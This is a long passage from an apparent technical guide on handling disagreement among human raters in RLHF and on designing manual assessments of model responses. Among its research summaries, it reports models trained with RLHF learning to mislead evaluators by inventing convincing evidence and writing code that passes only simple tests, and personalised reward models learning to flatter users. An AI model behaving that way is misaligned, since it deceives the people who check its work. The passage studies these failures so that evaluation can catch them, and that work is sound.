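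Distributional preference learning gives each response a mean score and a spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the size of a spread has no fixed meaning. They fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for passing a low standard of quality and one for passing a high standard. Suppose the standards are at scores of 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one. If its score follows a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation must both be 0.5.

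They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with split votes. But the extra labels came from other reward models and automatic judges, so the spreads partly reflect those models' ratings.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer who has repeat judgements can multiply each rater's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining a rater's results on their four consistency tests into this score. A rater who scores 0.9 on three tests and 0.3 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.75 if the developer averages the results, but 0.3 if the developer uses the lowest. Nobody has shown that such weights improve a trained model, and the 18.6% label-flip result doesn't test this.

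Most datasets have no repeats, so other methods infer reliability from how often a rater agrees with everyone else. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from 1979. The method assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be a tie, and estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the true one is A, B or a tie. It alternates between inferring the true preferences from the votes and updating the estimates for each rater until the results settle. It then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

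This last adjustment is mild. At a moderate setting of 1 for the method's scaling parameter, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair that splits equally reliable raters three to two gets 0.51. No setting lowers a pair's weight below 0.5. The researchers report better results on alignment benchmarks than with standard training.

The earlier steps can work against raters with minority views. If the method estimates that a rater matches the hidden true preference only 20% of the time and picks the opposite response the other 80%, it treats that rater's vote for A as evidence for B, at odds of four to one. This is useful when a rater has misread the scale, but it can also reverse the votes of someone who consistently holds a minority view. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and not a single correct answer, but the method can still reverse those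 votes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) tested a related approach with 100 scripted raters on simulated robot tasks. The method combined several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and recovered much of the performance lost to unreliable feedback. But the researchers generated all the raters' choices from the same true reward, so every disagreement was an error. Such tests support weighting as a way to handle mistakes, but they don't show how it affects differences in values. A developer can reduce the risk of discounting those differences by basing weights on each rater's self-agreement and checking whether any group of raters ends up with low weights.

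### Averaging the scores of known groups

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask what a single policy should maximise when it serves several types of user. They assume that each type follows its own Bradley-Terry formula. Adding 5 to every score of one type would not change its predicted choices, so a sound way of combining the types has to rank responses the same way before and after. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a fixed weighted sum does this. If everyone counts equally, the weighted sum is the average.

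| Response | Score for type 1 | Score for type 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A, after adding 5 for type 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B, after adding 5 for type 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Averaging the scores ranks A first in both cases. Choosing the response with the highest minimum score changes the result from B to A, even though the raters' choices would be the same in both cases.

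Ordinary training follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, so it doesn't maximise the average value to users. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so training favours it. The researchers also estimated scores for political groups from 1,519 survey questions. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking.

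Bringing training closer to the average requires some information about raters. If the developer knows which judgements came from the same person, it can estimate how much people differ:

variance = chance that one person chooses A twice − (chance that a random person chooses A)²

Suppose response A gets 80% of the votes. If everyone chooses A 80% of the time, the variance between people in their probability of choosing A is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. If 80% of people always choose A and the rest never do, it is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO's formula. The correction is only approximate, but in a simulation it moved the policy closer to the best one.

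When every type of annotator votes on every pair of responses, an exact method is to train only on the pairs where all types agree. Given enough data, this leads to the right policy. Suppose response A is worth 2 points more than response B to one type and 1 point less to another, so its average lead is 0.5. The types choose A with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, so both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time, a ratio of 2.72. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, and dividing by the number of types, two, gives the average lead of 0.5.

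But in this example the method discards 68% of the pairs. With ten types that each choose A half the time, it would discard 99.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO can't avoid this when there are more than three types, because any direct loss that reaches the right policy with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data can train a reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the pairs with the result and then run DPO, though this takes more training and storage.

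The researchers tested the exact method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, relabelled for three invented types who liked long, medium or short text. Agreement with the average score rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. To build the training set, they redrew the three types' votes on each pair until all three agreed, so the test didn't include the method's main drawback, which is that it loses data.

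Averaging also gives more weight to people who choose more reliably. Their scores are further apart, so they pull the average more than an equally large group who feel just as strongly but choose less reliably.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began from an impossibility result. They compare what a group gets from a policy trained on everyone's feedback with what it would get from a policy trained for that group alone:

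shortfall ≥ constant × distinctiveness × (1 − group's share of the feedback)

Distinctiveness measures how far the group's choices differ from other groups' choices. The shortfall is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. In a test where GPT-4 simulated the raters, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time and the other's 67% of the time when the groups were equal in size. When the second group was ten times larger than the first, accuracy fell to 42% for the smaller group and rose to 72% for the larger one.

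The proposed remedy is to choose the policy that does best for whichever group does worst:

maximise the lowest group's average reward − b × KL(policy, starting policy)

If the groups are unknown, the method first sorts the raters by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeating. In the test, this sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. Policy training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the policy for that group. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the starting model 60% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for a policy trained on the ten-to-one feedback. GPT-4 judged responses to only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. But the minority also did better on the other two datasets.

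Max-min can't meet the theorem's standard either, since no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things. It only determines which group bears the loss. It also has the problem shown in the table above, because which group is worst off depends on where each group's scores start. A developer can set the starting points, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting policy, but that is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from comparisons.

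*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found a practical weakness in max-min training by repeating an experiment on film reviews, in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came near parity, because a reward model trained only on a small group's feedback has too little data. Their method learns one set of features from everyone's feedback and uses each group's feedback only to learn that group's weights on those features. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with max-min.

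Another option is to collect more judgements from the people whom a cheaper source of labels represents badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every comparison using profiles of the raters, then chose which labels to replace with the raters' own. In one setting, if a new label would improve both equally, the method gave a person whose labels scored 0.7 for quality about 2.5 times the priority of someone whose labels scored 0.9. Replacing 20% of the labels closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on the true ones. The raters were synthetic personas, so it is unclear how much of the gap the method would close with real people.

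### Separate reward models for groups and individuals

Personalisation removes the need for a compromise, but it requires enough feedback from each group or person. In Brodkey and colleagues' method for overlapping groups, a group that makes up 5% of users needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does for the same precision. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would require even more feedback, because ten yes-or-no traits can produce 1,024 combinations.

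Inferring groups of raters from their feedback has had weak results on real raters. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used OpenAI's summarisation data, which identifies the raters. They learned 16 numbers to represent each of 21 raters, divided the raters into two clusters and trained a reward model for each cluster. The cluster models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on everyone. The researchers conclude that clustering helps, but all three models were only slightly better than chance, on data where two raters agree 72% of the time. They also didn't compare their clusters with random ones of the same size.

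*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works without identifying the raters. It represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict those answers.

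They tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted a robot arm to do one job, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle.

| Kitchen jobs | Choices predicted: single reward model | Choices predicted: anonymous | Choices predicted: raters identified | Job done: single reward model | Job done: anonymous | Job done: raters identified |
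|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 83% | 84% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 72% | 78% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

Without the raters' identities, the method predicted their choices well, but the robot rarely did the right job. With three jobs, identifying the raters added only about 1 percentage point of accuracy but more than tripled the success rate, so accuracy was a poor measure of how the policy behaved. Anonymous feedback worked better on a simpler reaching task. The method predicted 93.5% of choices there, and the policy earned nearly as much reward as it did with identities.

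Predicting individual preferences is still hard for language models. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to rate personalised responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, similar to that of the stronger automatic judges. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of equally good responses, only one of which suits the user, and finds that leading models struggle to identify it.

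These results strengthen the objection that personalisation fits noise. Someone who has judged 20 pairs will seem to have a distinctive taste even if half the choices were careless. Learning what raters have in common from everyone's data reduces the problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, learns a few basic reward functions from everyone and only a set of weights for each rater. Asking raters to judge the same pairs again provides a direct check, since a personal model that has learned someone's real preferences should predict their second answers better than a shared model does.

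Personalisation can also lead a model to flatter its users. Someone who likes being told they are right will reward agreement, and a personal reward model will learn that preference just as it would learn a preference for short answers. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual preference. A developer could therefore personalise length, format and tone but keep one standard for factual claims. This protects users only if the reward model can separate style from factual accuracy, and a user who seems to prefer a "supportive tone" may be rewarding agreement.

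### Replacing the vote with a written rule

Some disputes require a policy decision. If raters disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, collecting more votes will measure the disagreement but not resolve it. The developer can write a rule, then ask raters or an automatic judge which response follows it. This approach needs no information about raters, but someone must have the authority to decide, and judges can still interpret the same rule differently.

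The main objection to using a rule is that it moves the dispute to the people who write it. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that combining views through shared principles may under-represent marginalised groups. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a 2026 position paper, accepts that fixed standards exclude many actual preferences. It argues for setting non-negotiable minimum standards first and accommodating different values only where those standards are met. It also describes a proposal for everyone affected to negotiate the standards.

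Neither reply removes the dispute, since people can disagree about where to set the floor or who should negotiate. But outsiders can read and challenge a published rule, which they can't do with the weight a reward model implicitly gives each group. The case for a rule is strongest on safety and factual accuracy. It is weak on how long an answer about necklaces should be, because a rule there would only impose its author's taste.

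### Matching the treatment to the cause

| Cause of disagreement | Treatment | Information needed | Evidence from a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Correct the labels, or give unreliable raters less weight | Rater identities, ideally with repeats | Benchmark gains for weights based on agreement with others; **no known test** for weights based on repeats |
| No settled preference | Record a tie, or give the answer little weight | Repeats | **No known test** |
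| Unclear prompt | Add the missing detail and collect new judgements | Raters' explanations | **No known test** |
| Different readings of "better" | Ask about each quality separately | Clearer instructions | *Safe RLHF* trained a policy this way |
| Close calls between similar answers | Keep every vote, and keep easy and hard pairs in the mix | Several votes per pair | Summarisation, scored by word overlap |
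| Lasting differences in taste | Personalise, or average across types if everyone must get the same answer | Rater identities or types, and information about users | Simulated robots for personalisation; invented length preferences for averaging |
| A small group that training neglects | Buy more of its judgements, share features across groups, or use max-min | Group membership | Mostly simulated raters |
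| Disputes over safety or refusal | Write a rule | An accountable author | Constitutional AI trained a policy on written principles; **no known test** of whether a rule treats minorities better than a vote |

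## Setting up a manual assessment of responses

A developer who drops disputed pairs, gives some raters less weight or writes a new rule is acting on a theory of why people disagreed. Manual assessment can test that theory, but it is slow, so the developer needs to make most of the decisions about how to run it before anyone starts reading responses.

### Choosing the question

The question "Is this a good response?" is too vague for assessors to answer. A developer usually wants to know whether the response is correct, whether it follows the rules, or whether it satisfied the user. The answers can differ, since a refusal may follow the rules but annoy the user, and a wrong answer may please a user who doesn't know it is wrong. Assessors can check correctness against outside sources and rule-following against the rules themselves, but to judge satisfaction they need the rest of the conversation,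 and even then they are guessing how the user felt.

Assessors find it hard to judge such questions separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave crowdworkers some model responses written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradictions, yet the crowdworkers reported more of both. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then find faults to match it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that people evaluating chatbot answers often confused one criterion with another, and that becoming more familiar with the criteria did not necessarily make them more accurate.

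Asking about specific faults also avoids a problem with grades. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove that averaging grades from 1 to 5 can reverse an assessor's real preference. Suppose an assessor values responses on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to get a grade. Model X always writes responses worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of model Y's responses are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. Y has the higher average grade, 3.5 compared with 3, although its responses are worth less on average, 2.6 compared with 3.0. Averaging over several assessors adds another problem, because one may use only the top of the scale and another only the bottom. Counting the responses that contain a false statement avoids both problems, though assessors can still miss some false statements.

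### Writing the protocol

The protocol defines each fault, gives borderline examples and lists the sources assessors may consult. A good starting point is Hosking and colleagues' checklist, which covers harmful content, poor grammar, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, unreasonable refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request and self-contradiction. They told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and to judge each fault separately, so that a true but irrelevant statement would fail only on relevance. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 on factual errors, which take work to check, to 0.94 on refusals, which are easy to recognise.

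If the developer also wants an overall verdict, assessors should give it before they see the checklist. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had checked for faults and from people who had never seen the list. The first group's scores were more closely related to the listed faults, so the checklist had changed what people thought mattered.

Assessors then practise on responses outside the sample and discuss their disagreements. One session may not be enough. For *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which uses simulated participants to find flaws in plans for behavioural experiments, four of the researchers rated critiques of such plans over several rounds. Agreement was still low after the second round. Between the third and fourth rounds, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for critiques of structural errors and from 0.71 to 0.85 for critiques of missed opportunities.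 Some of that gain may have come from learning one another's opinions. A developer can test for this by giving the finished protocol to an assessor who took no part in the discussions. If this assessor agrees with the others much less often than they agree with one another, the others are relying on an understanding that the protocol doesn't state, and it needs more detail.

### Drawing the sample

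The sample should be a random selection from whatever the developer wants to draw a conclusion about, such as one month's responses or one batch of training pairs. If a share p of n assessed responses turns out to be faulty, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 30% of 200 sampled responses are faulty, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 24% and 36%. A margin of 3 points requires 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03², or about 900 responses. If two assessors each spend ten minutes on every response, 200 responses take a combined 67 hours and 900 take 300 hours.

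Those figures are for a single overall rate, and most checks need more than that. A developer who wants to know how often raters preferred a faulty response can use only the 60 faulty ones, which gives a margin of up to 13 points. Comparing two models on separate samples of 200 gives a margin of 9 points on the difference. If a serious fault never appears in 200 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

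Responses from the same conversation also give the developer less information than the same number from separate conversations, because a misunderstanding in one answer often carries over to the next. If the 200 responses come from 50 conversations, four from each, and faults within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the sample gives about as much information as 105 independent responses. The margin of error grows to nearly 9 percentage points.

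A developer can include more of the responses that matter most, as long as the final calculation corrects for it. Suppose 5% of a product's responses get a thumbs-down, and assessors find faults in 60 of 100 of these and in 20 of 100 other responses. Although 40% of the assessed responses were faulty, the overall rate of faulty responses is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20%, or 22%.

None of these margins allows for assessors' mistakes. If 30% of responses are faulty, and assessors catch 70% of those and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, they will report a rate of 24.5%. A larger sample would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The developer can estimate how many faulty responses assessors miss by slipping in some with known faults.

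### Hiding what could influence the verdict

Assessors shouldn't know which model wrote a response, or how the raters, users or automatic judge being tested evaluated it. Researchers often skip the second precaution. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read an automatic judge's scores and reasons on 254 criteria and marked 97.5% of them reasonable. *RobustMAD* (2026) reports a similar check of a GPT-5 judge on 370 questions. The paper acknowledges that scoring blind reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, but argues that giving five separate scores per answer would have worn the experts out.

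A high rate of such endorsements is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to review the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, experts would endorse 90% of the output of a perfect judge and still 80% of the output of a judge that was wrong 30% of the time.

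When assessors need a reference answer, they can record one verdict before reading it and another after. The difference between the two shows how much the reference changed their minds. The experts in *AbGen* (2025), who scored experiments that language models had designed, worked in this order. The researchers reasoned that an expert who saw the reference first might mark down a good design for differing from it.

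Two assessors should judge each response without consulting each other. If each independently catches 70% of faults, at least one of them will catch 91%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a fault that one person misses is often hard for the other to see. A third person, the adjudicator, compares the two records and settles the differences. Confidence ratings help the adjudicator find doubtful cases on which both assessors agreed. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), which tests whether language models can write a plausible next message from the user, describes a compact version of this process. AI researchers took random packets of 100 examples and, working blind, gave each example a fault label, a yes-or-no decision and a confidence rating.

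### A completed record

Suppose a user says a recipe needs 300 g of rice for 4 people and asks for a one-sentence answer on how much to cook for 10. The model recommends 700 g, then adds in a second sentence that this gives everyone a generous 75 g. The finished record might look like this.

| | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty passage | None | "700 g" | "700 g" |
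| Reason | – | 300 g for 4 people is 75 g each, so 10 people need 750 g | The sum is right, and the response also contradicts itself |
| Does it follow the user's instructions? | No | No | No |
| Faulty passage | Second sentence | Second sentence | Second sentence |
| Reason | User asked for one sentence | User asked for one sentence | Both assessors are right |
| Was the user satisfied? | Cannot judge | Probably not | Cannot judge, because the conversation ends here |
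| Confidence about correctness | High | High | High |
| Time spent | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The developer records the adjudicator's verdicts in a separate column and keeps the assessors' original judgements. Overwriting those judgements would hide, for example, that a confident assessor had missed an error in a simple sum after reading for one minute. The developer also needs them to calculate agreement across the sample and to see which faults assessors tend to miss.

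To settle a disagreement, the adjudicator needs the passage each assessor quoted and the reason they gave. If the assessors had recorded only "yes" and "no", the adjudicator would have to assess the response from scratch and would only be adding a third vote.

### What misleads assessors

A confident tone makes false statements harder to catch. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. They then compared the errors that crowdworkers reported with the errors that the researchers found by checking carefully.

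| Style of response | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the rise in errors they found could be due to chance, and they knew what they were testing. But neither weakness is likely to explain an elevenfold gap between the two groups on the assertive responses. More assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on those scores could learn to reward confidence.

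The evidence on length is weaker. The same crowdworkers gave longer responses higher scores until repetition became a problem, but the longer responses may also have contained more useful material. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators were more satisfied with dense answers and found answers more credible when they cited several references, even when the references were mediocre. A protocol can counter this by having assessors open each reference before giving credit for it.

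Time limits matter most when a model has already been trained to please people who are in a hurry. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now well out of date. In one task, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model argue for one of them. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared how often people accepted wrong answers from the models before and after RLHF.

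| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model trained on public chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. On the reading task, they had learned to invent convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming task, people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Its wrong programs then often passed every test that people wrote. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't trying less hard. Models trained on true correctness misled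 people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

The researchers didn't vary the time limits, so the study can't show how much extra time would have helped. But the correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, so careful readers could find them. The programming result also gives developers a reason to check a trained model in ways that training didn't reward. Assessors who repeat the raters' quick checks will probably miss the same faults.

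Assessors also need the right skills, some of which come with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check facts in sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. Familiarity could explain some of the gain, because both rounds used the same sentences and the same pool of people.

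### Help from AI

AI tools can speed up an assessment, but assessors may adopt the tools' mistakes. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help on the 280 sentences about which their fact-checking model was least confident. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Only a list of search results and quotations from web pages, shown without the model's verdict, significantly raised accuracy, to 73.3%. When the model's verdict was wrong, people with this list were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% without it.

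Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to around 85% when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In the later round, with more practised people, the list of evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone.

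Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of safety-related tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three people for each question. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, were right only 20.6% of the time. In a second method, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. This lowered the groups' accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed with either method, because assisted groups did better on the questions that the models got right.

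These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The AI assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably made them worse at factual questions. Even so, the pattern is a serious problem for using manual assessment as a check, because an assessor who copies an AI model's errors provides no independent evidence about an automatic judge that makes the same errors. Until someone finds a safer form of help, assessors can use AI to gather sources, but should record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

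### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Assessors are human and disagree too, so a developer needs a reason to trust them more than raters. In the rice example, anyone can check the answer by redoing the sum. A study of psychiatrists tests what happens when judgments can't be checked by arithmetic.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual assessment of chatbot responses. The researchers wrote 90 messages like those that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answered each message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through a rubric that described each score, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then independently scored all 360 responses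 from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each response.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha. By the convention they follow, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
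| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

If other psychiatrists varied as much as these three, a developer would need to average ratings from about 10 of them to reach a reliability of 0.8 on active listening, and from about 42 to reach it on boundaries. The researchers argue that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's view.

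The paper emphasises that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. In the paper's results, however, the difference was slightly larger, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but at 0.137 points on a five-point scale it is small. Agreement was poor on every topic, and somewhat worse on the most dangerous ones.

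Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first considered whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score (4.19). Expert B (3.76) cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Expert C (3.64) emphasised cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the person.

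They disagreed most about boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. A only required the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

Different standards are enough to produce the negative alpha, even if the psychiatrists did not rank the responses in opposite orders. If each of three people gave every response one fixed score, and the three scores were different, alpha would be about −0.5. The researchers also point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so A's score was almost no help in predicting C's, and the two mainly disagreed about how strictly to score.

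The researchers conclude that more calibration wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but held different professional views, that long discussion might produce conformity, and that adjudication assumes there is a right answer to find. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The argument is persuasive about what an AI should have to say, but the boundaries item combined that question with the factual one of whether a response said that it came from an AI. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the factual question. Rating it separately would have produced reliable labels and left the developer to decide whether to require the disclaimer.

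### What three raters can and cannot show

Three people are enough to prove that qualified experts can disagree badly even with shared training and a detailed rubric, and the researchers describe the study as an existence proof. Each person assessed 360 responses, so the differences in their average strictness are also far too large to be due to chance.

The study can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, because only one participant took each. All three trained in the United States. Nobody scored the same response twice, so an unknown part of the disagreement about individual responses could come from psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. The interviews came after the scoring, and people's explanations of their past choices may not describe how they made those choices.

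C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78) are also ambiguous. The researchers take them to mean that C found the responses especially dangerous, which would fit C's low scores elsewhere. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every quality, which would mean that C found the responses the safest and that C's scores don't reflect one consistent outlook. C's explanation of the boundaries scores doesn't depend on how the harm scores are read, so it remains the study's clearest link between a stated view and a pattern of scores.

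### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, provides a much larger comparison. Physicians decided whether a response met a single written criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. According to the paper, the original HealthBench results put agreement between physicians, and between physicians and an AI grader, at 55% to 75%.

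Physicians answered "yes" 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.38, which is low but well above the psychiatrists' best alpha of 0.209. Narrower questions may partly explain the difference, although the topics and the people also differed.

Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance, which the researchers couldn't separate because no physician judged the same case twice. They also detected no benefit from judging cases in one's own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received. 94.1% of cases had only two physicians,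 so a split usually can't be used to tell which side most physicians would take.

The most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the prompt left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded. A separate panel of physicians had sorted some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that a response handles an open medical question well, but they find it harder to agree when missing details lead each of them to imagine a different patient, a problem that Expert B also described. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding it would help with some cases but leave most of the disagreement in place.

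Physicians' disagreement also makes an AI grader's results hard to interpret. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that one AI grader had a macro F1, a measure of accuracy, of 0.698 against individual physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The grader predicted a physician's answer at least as well as a typical physician did, but nobody has established which answer is right in the cases where physicians disagreed.

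### Which questions an assessment can settle

A developer can sort disagreements by whether assessors change their verdicts after reading each other's reasons. Assessor 1 would change the verdict on the rice as soon as Assessor 2 pointed out the sum. The same is true of other questions that evidence can answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the source, whether code passes a thorough set of tests, or whether a response includes a required warning. Assessors with the time and skill to check can settle these, and the developer can then correct the training labels with some confidence.

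Assessors who agree on what a response contains but reach different verdicts are applying different standards. They can document how far apart they are and why, but someone with the authority to set the standard has to choose between those standards. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each quality before averaging any scores. Where reliability is poor, they suggest that experts state their approach in advance so that the developer can keep scores from different approaches separate. They also recommend closer human review of the most disputed kinds of response once the system is in use.

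When a prompt lacks context, assessors who disagree may both be right. For example, if a response about medication is safe for an adult but dangerous for a child, two assessors may disagree only because they pictured different patients. The adjudicator can record both verdicts and the conditions under which each applies, so the developer can see what detail the prompt lacks.

The hardest of the three original questions is whether the user was satisfied. Assessors can establish what the user did next, such as repeating the request or pointing out a mistake, but they can only infer how the user felt, and only the user can correct that inference.

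## Checking automatic judges and reward models against manual labels

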